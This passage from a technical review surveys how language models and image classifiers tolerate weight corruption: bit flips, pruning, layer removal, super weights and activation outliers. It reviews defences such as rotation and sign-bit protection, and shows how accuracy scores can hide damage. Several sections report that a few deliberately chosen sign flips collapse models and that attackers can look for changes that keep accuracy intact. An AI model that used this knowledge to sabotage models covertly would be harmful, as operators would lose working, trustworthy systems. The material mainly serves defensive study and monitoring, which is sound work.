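If few weights are critical, an operator can protect those few and leave the rest alone, for instance by storing extra copies of their sign bits or adding an error-correcting code. Galil and colleagues tested this against an established method of choosing harmful flips, which they allowed up to ten flips. The table gives the share of accuracy that each network lost:

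| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

For ResNet-50, 0.001% is only about 250 weights, very few for so large an improvement. Galil and colleagues write that protecting 1% defeats the attack on every model they tried, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy. Protecting the sign bits of the most critical weights also made networks do much better under 100,000 random sign flips, while protecting a random 20% of the sign bits barely helped.

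Storing weights as 8-bit integers removed the vulnerability to single flips in Hong and colleagues' digit recogniser, but it is a weaker defence against chosen sign flips. A weight with the wrong sign is still an ordinary value, well within the format's range. Galil and colleagues report that two or three chosen flips made 8-bit versions of VGG-11 and MobileNet-V2 lose over 99% of their accuracy. Even a ResNet-18 with only two possible weight values lost 90% after five flips.

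Hong and colleagues made networks less vulnerable to exponent flips by limiting the signals between layers. When they capped each layer of AlexNet at the largest signal it produces in normal operation, the share of vulnerable parameters fell from 47% to 5% with no loss of accuracy. In VGG16, the share fell from 41% to 12%. A tighter cap of 6 left fewer vulnerable parameters in AlexNet but reduced the intact network's accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8%.

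Sun and colleagues instead changed the training, repeatedly applying a small harmful change to the weights and teaching the network to perform well despite it. This steers the network away from weights where a small change sharply increases the error. After a deliberately harmful change of length 0.2, the ten-category ResNet-34 kept 87.9% accuracy, compared with 71.4% under the original training. Its undamaged accuracy also rose by almost two percentage points. A change of length 1 still reduced accuracy to about 11%, barely better than guessing.

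### How visible a collapse is

Anyone checking a service would soon notice any of these collapses. ResNet-34's 0.1% accuracy is no better than guessing. With two flipped signs, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept repeating an offer to help with the solution, and with four it kept saying it was a student. A small test is enough, because a model that normally solves 78% of a set of problems gets five random ones in a row wrong only about once in 1,900 attempts. Five straight failures are therefore good reason to suspect a fault.

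Milder damage takes a little more testing to detect. Hong and colleagues' threshold, a loss of a tenth of the model's accuracy, would lower their ResNet50 from 76% to about 68.5%. On 500 labelled photographs, that drop is about four times the typical sampling error. Mild damage also seems to be rare in large classifiers. In ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, nearly as many parameters had a bit flip that removed over 80% of the accuracy as had one that removed over 10%.

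Individual outputs can still look reasonable, especially when only part of a system breaks. Galil and colleagues flipped the sign of one parameter in the part of an object detector that extracts features from the picture, and left the parts that draw outlines intact. In their example, the detector still traced a dog's outline almost perfectly but mislabeled the dog, so someone who looked only at the outlines might think it was working. The detector's overall score for locating and naming objects fell from 0.40 to 0.01.

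An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to search for changes that preserve accuracy, and these differ from the changes found by searching for a collapse. When accuracy does collapse, Galil and colleagues point out that an operator may see the drop, and even suspect an attack, without being able to trace the cause. Flipping the signs of two weights among 30 billion leaves every value within its normal range, so looking through the weights is unlikely to reveal the changes. A bit-by-bit comparison with a reference copy would find both.

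## Language models with weights and layers removed

Engineers prune a model to make it smaller or faster. They set to zero the weights whose loss will affect it least, so pruning is the opposite of worst-case corruption. Researchers have removed half the weights of large language models in this way, and close to half the layers of one, with little loss on common tests. Whether the same models could lose half their weights to a fault depends on why the removed parts were dispensable.

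### The cost of deleting one weight

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, derived the estimate from which the pruning methods below descend. They start with the slope formula used above for random errors and add the curvature terms. If each weight i changes by δᵢ, the loss changes by about

Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

The first sum contains the slopes. The second contains the curvature along each weight, and the third, taken over pairs of different weights, contains their interactions. Le Cun and colleagues then make three assumptions. Training has reached a minimum of the loss, so every slope is zero and the first sum vanishes. Deletions do not interact, so the third sum vanishes too. And the loss is close enough to a quadratic curve that the formula needs no further terms. Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, which leaves

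cost of deleting w ≈ ½hw²

If a weight is 1.0 and the loss hardly curves along it (curvature h = 0.001), deleting it raises the loss by ½ × 0.001 × 1² = 0.0005. If another weight is only 0.05 but the loss curves steeply along it (h = 10), deleting it raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.05² = 0.0125, or 25 times as much. An engineer who deleted the smallest weights first would therefore remove the wrong one. Hassibi and Stork (1992) warn in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning* that this happens often, because a network may need some of its small weights to keep its error low.

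Flat directions, along which the weights can change with little effect on the loss, are common in large networks because training lowers the loss without making every weight matter. When a network has more weights than its task requires, many different settings of those weights produce nearly the same outputs.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the estimate on a digit recogniser with 2,578 parameters. Predicted and measured loss agreed up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the deletions began to interact, and the remaining weights were too large for the quadratic assumption to hold. With retraining after deletion, they could remove about 60% of the parameters with almost no change in training or test error. Random deletion did so badly that its curve would not fit on the same graph.

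In 1989 they also used the estimate to redesign an earlier recogniser with 10,000 parameters, and cut out its second-to-last layer, which held half of them. The squared error, which training minimises, rose tenfold on the training digits and by 50% on the test digits, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits than before.

### What the theory proves about spare neurons

A network can lose neurons harmlessly only if it has more than it needs. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) point out in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* that if a network works equally well without certain neurons, its designers could have left them out. A network of the smallest possible size for its task therefore tolerates no failures. Real networks tolerate some because their designers don't know the smallest size in advance and build them larger than necessary.

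Their bound expresses spare capacity as a margin of error. The task permits an error of ε, the intact network makes a smaller error ε′, and failures may use up the difference. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron that stops working and outputs zero changes the final output by at most C × w, where C is the largest value a neuron can output and w is the largest weight leading to the final output. The network is therefore certain to tolerate f failed neurons if

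f × C × w ≤ ε − ε′

With C = 1, w = 0.01 and a margin of 0.1, the guarantee covers ten neurons. If a second hidden layer of 1,000 neurons follows the first, again with no weight above 0.01, an error from the first layer can reach all 1,000 neurons and grow tenfold. The guarantee for the first layer then drops to one neuron. This matches the AlexNet experiment, where overwriting neurons one layer earlier did far more harm.

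The proof assumes that signals travel only forward, that the function between layers magnifies differences by no more than a fixed factor, and that a failed neuron outputs exactly zero. It covers the worst input and the worst choice of failed neurons, so most networks will tolerate more failures than it guarantees. The guarantee also depends on the largest weight in each layer, so a single enormous weight makes it useless.

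A follow-up, *Fatal Brain Damage* by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Volodin (2019), criticises bounds of this kind for being tight only when a network has no spare neurons, which is an unreasonable assumption in practice. It calculates averages instead. Suppose each neuron in a layer fails with a small probability p. Write xᵢ for the output of neuron i and sᵢ for the slope of the network's final output with respect to xᵢ. Losing neuron i changes the final output by about −xᵢsᵢ, so

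average error ≈ −p Σ xᵢsᵢ  and  variance ≈ p Σ (xᵢsᵢ)²

These formulas hold when simultaneous failures are rare enough to ignore and the layer is so wide that no single neuron contributes much of the signal. In the experiments, the expected number of failed neurons was at most one. The theory explains why a network with spare neurons survives a few random losses, but it does not predict that a language model will survive losing half its weights. Activation outliers also make it less plausible that no single neuron contributes much of the signal.

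### Half the weights

Those outliers are also why deleting the smallest weights fails in language models. They can be about 100 times larger than ordinary signals, so a small weight applied to an outlier may contribute more to an output than a large weight applied to an ordinary signal.

The Optimal Brain Damage estimate handles this when applied to each output separately. An output is a sum of products wⱼxⱼ, each a weight times its input signal, so deleting wⱼ changes the output by wⱼxⱼ for every token. Half the squared change, summed over many tokens, is ½wⱼ² Σxⱼ², which has the form ½hw² with h = Σxⱼ². Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, rank weights by |wⱼ| × √Σxⱼ², which gives the same order, and delete the lowest-ranked half for each output. Their method, called Wanda, measures the signals on 128 passages of web text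 and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

Frantar and Alistarh (*SparseGPT*, 2023) also avoid retraining, but they adjust the remaining weights in each layer to make up for the deleted ones, using a formula that goes back to Hassibi and Stork. The following results are for models with half the weights in their main layers deleted. OPT and LLaMA are model families from Meta.

| Model | How the weights were picked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
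|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Smallest first | 8.35 | about 43,000 | 70.3% | 31.1% |
| OPT-175B | SparseGPT | 8.35 | 8.21 | 70.3% | 70.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | Smallest first | 5.68 | 17.29 | 60.0% | 46.9% |
| LLaMA-7B | Wanda | 5.68 | 7.26 | 60.0% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | Wanda | 3.56 | 4.57 | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Wanda | 3.12 | 3.98 | 67.1% | 67.0% |

Accuracy here is an average over five sets of questions for OPT and seven for LLaMA. Sun, Liu and colleagues write that the pruned LLaMA-2-70B matches the intact model, and on these questions it does. But its perplexity rose by 28%, which means that the probability it typically gave to the correct next token fell from about 0.32 to 0.25. The damage was real, and the questions were too coarse to register it. Averages can hide changes as well. The pruned OPT-175B gained almost three points at predicting the last word of a passage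 and lost half a point on easy science questions. (Individual answers can change even where a total stays put, as a later section shows.)

Removing too many weights sharply worsens a language model's performance. When Wanda removed 70% of the weights in LLaMA-7B, perplexity reached 84.5, and adjusting the remaining weights lowered it only to 29.7, more than five times the original value. Pruning also harms smaller models more. Removing 50% of the weights with SparseGPT raised the perplexity of the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, from 27.7 to 36.9, but hardly changed that of the 66-billion-parameter model. Frantar and Alistarh suspect that the largest models have more parameters than they need, but they did not test this.

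### Whole layers

Removing an entire layer sounds far more drastic than removing scattered weights. It works because of residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the layer's output:

output = x + f(x)

A transformer layer outputs x + f(x), where x is the signal entering the layer and f(x) is what the layer computes from it. Each layer therefore adds a correction to a running total. If an engineer deletes a layer, x passes unchanged to the next one. Only one correction is missing, so the signal is still similar to those the next layer received in training. AlexNet has no residual connections, so deleting one of its layers would give the next layer signals unlike any it received in training.

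Each layer computes its correction from the total so far, so deleting a layer disturbs every later correction, and deleting an early layer disturbs more of them than deleting a late one. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) measured the angle between the signal entering a block of layers and the signal leaving it, then removed the block with the smallest angle. In most models this was a deep block that did not include the last layer. They then repaired the join with a small amount of further training on ordinary web text, a step they call healing.

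The experiments covered seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. The main test was MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. Scores stayed almost flat as layers were removed, then fell suddenly to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop came after the removal of about 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing, a small amount of fine-tuning after the layers were removed, delayed the drop slightly.

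In the healed models, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. A model could therefore have nearly normal perplexity while doing no better than chance on exam questions. In models pruned with Wanda, perplexity rose but accuracy held, so neither measure can replace the other.

Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last, regardless of the angles. Without healing, the scores quickly fell to near chance. With healing, the scores were about as good as when they chose layers by angle. Because healing took only a little ordinary text, the researchers conclude that it repaired the mismatch at the join and taught the model no new knowledge.

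### Long reasoning, arithmetic and code

Gromov and colleagues found that removing any number of layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its scores on both GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. The drop did not seem to come from having to write more before answering, because MMLU scores stayed flat even when the model wrote out its reasoning first. They suggested that the early layers hold most of the knowledge and that the deep layers matter for reasoning.

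Layer removal does the most damage when a model reasons at length, as newer models often do in answers thousands of tokens long. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested two models trained for such reasoning, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. Intact models of this kind solve more problems when they can reason for longer. Qwen3-8B mostly kept that benefit with one layer removed, but with two or three removed, extra reasoning stopped helping and scores dropped sharply. Removing one layer was enough to substantially harm s1.1-7B. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B's score fell to nearly zero once a tenth of its layers were removed, while its MMLU score declined only gradually.

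Many of the damaged models repeated the same text over and over. Wang, Lyu and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least ten times. For Qwen3-8B, the share of looping answers rose from 10% to 40% with one layer removed and to 100% with two. Merging neighbouring layers, a gentler method, caused no such increase in this model. Penalising repeated words made matters worse. With one layer removed, the strongest penalty cut accuracy on the competition problems from 48% to 12%.

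Further training on worked solutions almost eliminated the loops but did not restore the ability to reason. Before the extra training, a damaged s1.1-7B given a problem whose answer is 110 got stuck repeating one statement about divisibility. Afterwards, it wrote a tidy solution that started from the wrong prime number and ended with 5. The second reply is more dangerous for a user because its form shows no sign of the error.

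Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers that the intact versions had written. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original score on tests where it only had to choose among given answers, but 63% on tests where it had to write a solution or a program. In the most favourable case, where they retrained all the weights on GSM8K's own practice problems, the scores still fell well short:

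| Model | Intact | Layers removed | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |

Part of the loss was in basic arithmetic. One pruned model set up a problem about chickens and eggs correctly, then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. To test calculation separately from writing long answers, Shrestha and colleagues asked for sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first digit of the reply. Accuracy averaged 29% with a quarter of the layers removed, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. Programs also failed because of basic errors, such as when the model closed a square bracket with a round one.

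They also removed single layers, one at a time. Removing some layers, such as early ones in Qwen and some of the deeper ones in Llama, had little effect. Removing others caused steep drops in mathematics and code performance, though the text often remained fluent and summaries of news articles mostly kept their quality. When layer 24 was removed from Mistral-7B, the model answered correctly and then rambled, so its text got visibly worse but its score did not. The quality of a model's prose is therefore an unreliable guide to its accuracy.

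The lost ability may be recoverable. Shrestha and colleagues also examined a public model that Nvidia made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Even after some extra training, it kept less than half of the original model's GSM8K score, but Nvidia reports better results after further stages of training on mathematics and code.

### Do newer models have less to spare?

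Gromov and colleagues suggest one possible reason why smaller models tolerated less pruning: more training data per parameter might leave fewer parameters idle. They list this among their open questions, and later results do not settle it. Qwen3-8B lost its ability to do long reasoning after two layers were removed, while Llama-2-70B kept its MMLU score with more than a third of its layers gone, but these results come from different tests. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score also declined slowly as layers were removed.

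Differences in model size further complicate the comparison. Meta trained every Llama-2 model on the same two trillion tokens, so the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on ten times as much text per parameter as the 70-billion-parameter model. Pruning with Wanda lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 3.5 points and the larger model's by almost nothing. Either model size or the amount of training text per parameter could explain the difference. Pruning one model at several stages of its training, as Gromov and colleagues suggest, would be a cleaner test.

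### From pruning to faults

Pruning removes the weights ranked least harmful to lose, and the result depends heavily on the ranking. Wanda and smallest-first deletion each removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights without adjusting the rest, but smallest-first deletion raised perplexity about seven times as much. A fault follows no such ranking. SparseGPT and healing also compensate for what was removed, whereas unnoticed damage is left uncorrected.

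Pruning also sets weights only to zero, while a fault can set them to other values. Optimal Brain Damage estimates that changing a weight from w to v raises the loss by ½h(v − w)², where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Flipping a weight's sign therefore raises the loss four times as much as deleting it. If a fault turned a weight of 0.05 into 5, the estimated increase would be about 9,800 times that from deletion, though the quadratic approximation probably wouldn't hold for so large a change. The guarantee for spare neurons does not cover such a change either.

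The order in which abilities fail may carry over better. Layer removal spoiled long calculations and programs well before it spoiled exam answers, and Wen and colleagues found something similar with random bit errors, where the lightest damage left fluent text with false steps in it. Someone who monitors a model only with multiple-choice questions could miss both. (A later section compares how much pruning different monitoring tests detect.)

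A fault resembles pruning when it flips an exponent bit from 1 to 0 and shrinks the weight almost to zero. The pruning method Wanda removed half the weights in the main layers of LLaMA-2-70B at once, with almost no loss of accuracy. A random fault of this kind in those layers therefore has at least an even chance of hitting a weight the model can do without. The pruning results give no upper bound on the harm if it hits one of the others.

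## Language models that fail when one weight changes

Some weights are so important that corrupting just one of them can ruin a language model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, measured how often random faults hit such a weight in OPT-125M, the smallest OPT model. They stored the weights of the model's main layers as 8-bit integers and ran 500 trials, giving every bit of those weights a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping in each trial. Perplexity stayed close to its normal value of about 25 in most trials. It rose above 100, which Liu and Chen count as a failure, in 26 trials (5.2%), and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

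### Two hundred thousand flips per trial

The main layers of OPT-125M have about 85 million weights, or 680 million bits, so a typical trial flipped about 204,000 bits. The chance that at least one of a weight's eight bits flips is 1 − 0.9997⁸, or about one in 400. About 25,000 weights had their sign bit flipped, which changes an 8-bit integer more than flipping any other bit. The model tolerated these errors in 19 out of 20 trials.

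The error rate is far higher than real memory produces, so the 5.2% figure does not predict what would happen on a working machine. The number of flips varied by only a fraction of a percent between trials, so the failed trials had about as much damage as the others, but in more harmful places.

To find which flips caused the failures, Liu and Chen took representative failed trials, narrowed down the set of flips and applied the remaining ones one at a time to an intact model. In OPT-125M, flipping the sign bit of a single weight was enough to raise perplexity from 25 to about 2,480. They also confirmed one such flip in each of two larger models, which raised perplexity from 5.2 to about 21,800 in Llama-2-7B and from 6.1 to about 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B.

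The failure rate gives a rough estimate of how many bits are fatal. If there are k fatal bits and flipping any one causes a failure, the probability that a trial flips none of them is 0.9997ᵏ. Setting this equal to 94.8%, the share of trials that did not fail, gives a k of about 180, or one bit in 3.8 million. Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of 1,000 similar trials, and the same calculation gives about 115 fatal bits among 52 billion. Both estimates are too high if some failures needed several flips together.

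Such bits are hard to detect from average scores. Suppose a model scores 60% on questions with four options but drops to 25%, the level of guessing, in 5.2% of trials. Its average score falls by 1.8 points, the same as if every trial had lowered the score by 1.8 points. Huang and colleagues, who flipped one random bit per run, also reported averages, so their losses of a few points may combine many harmless flips with a few ruinous ones. In that case, an operator with one damaged copy would have either a nearly unharmed model or a ruined one, rather than one with the average loss.

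### A large signal multiplies the error

The fatal flips that Liu and Chen traced in OPT-125M all hit weights that multiply the same input channel, or position in the row of numbers entering a layer. That channel is an activation outlier, with a signal that reaches about 6 while the signals around it mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. An error of ΔW in a weight changes the output by xΔW, where x is the signal that the weight multiplies. With a scale of 0.003125, as in the earlier example of an 8-bit weight, a flipped sign bit changes the weight by 0.4. The resulting output error is 0.08 for a signal of 0.2 and 2.4 for a signal of 6, which is 30 times as large. The squared error, which the pruning formulas use to estimate harm, is 900 times as large.

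Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits ΔW, the change a bit flip can make to a weight. In the digit recogniser of Hong and colleagues, this was enough to prevent any single flip from doing serious damage. But it does not limit x, the input that the weight multiplies, so a language model with outliers in x can fail after one flip even in a format without exponent bits.

In Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the fatal weight multiplied the channel with the highest peak in its layer (9.4 in Llama and 141 in Qwen). In OPT-125M, the channel's peak was the second highest of 768. These three cases support the mechanism, but Liu and Chen picked them because they had failed, so they do not show how often a flip on an outlier channel is fatal. In OPT-125M, such flips must rarely be fatal. The outlier channel feeds 3,072 weights in that layer alone, and about 60% of trials would have flipped the sign bit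 of at least one of them, but only 5.2% of trials failed. Whether a flip is fatal must also depend on what later layers do with the wrong output.

### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, had already found single weights on which a whole model depends. Setting one such weight to zero could raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Apple's summary of this work, *The Super Weight*, gives the example of Llama-7B, which cannot produce meaningful text without its one super weight. Deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, does the model little harm.

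A super weight usually sits in one of the first layers, in the matrix that narrows the signal back to the model's normal width. It produces an enormous activation, which the residual connections carry through the later layers in the same channel and at the same size, whatever the prompt. Among other effects, this activation lowers the probability of very common words such as "the". Removing the super weight makes those words much more probable and content words less probable.

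In the faults that Liu and Chen traced, a large outlier signal entered the damaged weight and magnified its error. A super weight instead creates the outlier, so losing it alters the input to every later layer. Those layers can smooth out one wrong value but cannot replace a signal that they all rely on. This may explain why a super weight can be so critical in an early layer, where models usually recover well from errors. When Huang and colleagues disturbed single calculations in a small Microsoft model called Phi, accuracy on science questions was between 81.3% and 82.2% for errors in any of the first 29 layers, and slightly lower only for the last three.

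Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion in five models, using the super weights that Yu and colleagues had published. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
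| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

The same weights also matter for different inputs. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest signals in all 1,000 passages tested.

Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights in each of five further models, and perplexity changed by less than 0.2% in all of them. The experiment shows that size is a poor way to find super weights, but it does not establish their conclusion that super weights are not universal, because the five models may have super weights that are not their largest weights. One of the five, Llama-3.1-8B, is a close relative of Llama-3-8B, which failed when they deleted its published super weights.

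OLMo-7B is the odd case in the table because it still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly after its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to a few fixed answers and takes the most probable, without requiring the model to write anything. The right answer can therefore rank first even when the model assigns all of them very low probabilities.

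In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) describes a similar result for Qwen3-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. When Wesel set the model's super weights to zero, it answered a question about a noodle restaurant with "Oh Oh" and rows of asterisks. It still scored better than guessing on 570 MMLU questions, because the scoring compared only the letters A to D. Wesel produced the gibberish at a setting that makes word choice unusually random, but the intact model stayed coherent at that setting. At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its reply at once, so a user might have seen an empty answer. The other mixture-of-experts models in this small experiment still wrote coherent text after their super weights were set to zero.

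### Outliers in newer models

*LLM.int8()* (2022) and other early studies described activation outliers in models now several generations old. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, looked for them in 24 newer models, running about 19.5 million tokens through each. They counted a signal as a massive activation if it exceeded 100 and was more than 1,000 times the median signal for the same token. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one.

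The largest signal, or peak, was 696,320 in Google's Gemma-3-27B but only in the hundreds or low thousands in the Qwen3.5 models. Within a family, larger models usually had larger peaks. Longer training may also raise the peak, which grew by a third in one model between 5 trillion and 20 trillion training tokens. In two comparisons at similar size, mixture-of-experts models had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models, though unknown differences in training could account for some of that.

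A model with a lower peak can still fail. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a peak of 1,512, compared with 35,328 for the ordinary Qwen3-32B, yet Galil and colleagues used two sign flips to bring a version of it to 0% on mathematics problems. An outlier's size relative to the signals around it may matter more for faults than its absolute size, because a layer normally rescales its input before multiplying it by the weights. Chen and colleagues were studying how hard the models are to quantize and did not inject faults.

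Models seem to use these outliers. In the attention step, each token gathers information from the tokens before it, and its attention must add up to a fixed total even if nothing earlier is relevant. According to one explanation cited by Chen and colleagues, outliers help the model direct unneeded attention somewhere harmless. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that massive activations appear at the same tokens that attract this surplus attention. Deleting the outliers can therefore degrade a model.

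Developers may still be able to avoid outliers by changing how they train models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers replaced the usual training algorithm and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the outliers that normally appear. Flipping bits in such a model would be a good test of how much of the fragility comes from outliers.

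### Spreading the signal by rotation

For models that already have outliers, Liu and Chen propose to spread each large signal over many channels. They multiply a layer's input by a matrix Q and its weights by the transpose of Q:

Y = XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so QQᵀ is the identity matrix and the two changes cancel. Apart from rounding, the layer computes the same output as before. For two channels, the basic step turns signals a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Signals of 6 and 0, for example, both become 4.24. Repeating the step with more channels spreads the signal further, leaving 6/√n in each of n channels. In OPT-125M the method spreads the strongest outliers over 512 channels, so no single weight multiplies the full 6, and each channel carries about 0.27, hardly more than an ordinary signal.

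A rotation preserves the sum of the squared signals (512 × 0.265² ≈ 36 = 6²). If random flips change the rotated weights by about as much as they changed the original ones, the average squared error in the output also stays about the same. But the rotation replaces a few huge errors with many small ones, which do the model little harm.

Liu and Chen tested this with 1,000 random trials on each of four models, at the same error rate as before:

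| Model | Flips per trial | Failures without rotation | Worst perplexity without rotation | Worst perplexity with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.9 million | 2 | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | about 32,500 | 8.4 |

No rotated model failed. This is strong evidence that rotation protects Qwen2.5-7B, which failed 34 times without it. The other three models failed so rarely without rotation that 1,000 trials with no failures could easily be luck. For them, the drop in worst perplexity is more convincing, and Liu and Chen warn against reading zero failures as zero risk.

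Rotation also helped against flips chosen to do harm. In eight unprotected models, 2 to 18 such flips pushed perplexity above 100. With rotation, OPT-125M withstood 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B withstood 99. The other six models were still below that perplexity threshold when the test ended at 100 flips.

QuaRot, an older rotation method developed for quantization, protected the four models from random flips just as well. Liu and Chen's version instead mixes the strongest channels most and the others less, which saves time and gave three small models more protection against chosen flips. On an Nvidia H200 processor, their rotation added 5–14% to the time for reading a prompt and 0.5–10% to the time for generating a token. QuaRot added 14–68% to the reading time. The new method needed less than 0.6% extra storage.

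Liu and Chen flipped bits only in the 8-bit weights of the main layers. They did not test flips in the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), the normalization layers, the scales that convert integers back into weights, or the data that describes the rotation itself. These are a small part of the model but include some of its most sensitive values. The rotation cannot simply be extended to normalization layers, because they multiply each channel by its own factor and would give a different result after the channels are mixed. It also would not help much with a flip in the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight, because the error is so large that multiplying it by even a small input would ruin the output.

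### Single flips and multiple-choice scores

Most research on chosen bit flips applies several at once. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) instead flipped one bit at a time in 8-bit weights. They tested the top 64 candidate bits from each of five existing selection methods for Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and measured perplexity and accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions.

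The methods had ranked the candidates among the most harmful bits in the model, but 747 of the 960 flips reduced the model's accuracy by less than a tenth. The results depended heavily on the method and the model. On Llama-2-7B, one method's 64 flips all reduced accuracy by at least a tenth, while another's all had a smaller effect. On Gemma-2-2B, only five of 320 flips reduced accuracy by a tenth or more.

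Wang, Larson and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-2B held up so well partly because its activation outliers differ from those of other models, but they did not test this. Chen and colleagues measured activations of almost 3,000 in Gemma-2-2B, so it does have outliers. It may also have held up because the five methods missed its most critical bits.

The most damaging method on Llama-2-7B affected perplexity and MMLU accuracy very differently. Of its 64 flips, 61 raised perplexity from 8.4 to more than 1,000, but 63 reduced MMLU accuracy by only 10% to 50% of its original value. Those MMLU losses are more serious than they sound, because the intact model scored 47.1% and guessing scores about 25%. A model that had lost all its knowledge would therefore lose only 47% of its original accuracy.

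The model's answers were much worse than its scores suggested. For 60 of the 64 flips, its most probable next token was something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions. If the scoring had required the model to produce a letter, accuracy for those flips would have been at most 10%, a relative loss of almost 80% or more. The reported scores are possible only if the scoring compared the four letters with one another and ignored all other tokens.

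The damage was easier to see with open-ended questions. Wang, Larson and colleagues repeated the same 64 flips in three models that answer questions about pictures and contain a version of Llama-2-7B. Every flip reduced accuracy by at least half. These models had to write their answers rather than choose a letter, but the comparison is not exact because the models and tasks also differ.

Another method caused damage that barely lowered accuracy. On Llama-2-7B, 18 of its 64 flips made the model give the same answer to more than half of the MMLU questions, and for 16 of those flips the answer was A. Only four of the 64 flips reduced accuracy by a tenth or more, so at least 14 of the 18 reduced it by less than that, if at all.

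This is possible because a bias towards one letter also produces right answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 250 of which have A as the right answer. It gets 130 of those and 340 of the others right, 470 in all. After a flip, it might answer A 550 times and get 230 of the A questions and 220 of the others right. The total is then 450, a relative loss of about 4%, although the model does far worse on the 750 questions where A is wrong. Wang, Larson and colleagues don't report how often the intact Llama-2-7B answers A, so some of the flips may only have strengthened an existing preference. An operator who knows the intact model's usual share of each letter could detect such a shift by counting its answers, without marking them.

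## Models with the same accuracy and different behaviour

A model can change many of its answers and keep the same score. Suppose an intact model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. After its weights change, it gets 50 of those questions wrong and 50 that it had missed right. Accuracy is still 70%, but the original and changed models give different answers to 100 questions. If another 30 answers change from one wrong option to another, the models differ on 130 questions. Someone who compares only which answers were marked right or wrong will find just the first 100.

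Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two models both have accuracy α, the share of questions both get right can lie anywhere between 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and α. High accuracy therefore limits hidden changes much more than middling accuracy does. At 60% accuracy, the overlap can be as low as 20%, so up to 80% of the answers can have switched between right and wrong. At 95%, the overlap is at least 90%, so at most 10% can have switched.

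Most of the evidence that models with the same accuracy can behave differently comes from quantization and pruning. Engineers who quantize or prune a model alter it on purpose and keep the original, so they can compare the two versions answer by answer. Few people who suspect a fault have an undamaged copy to compare against.

### Measuring how far two models differ

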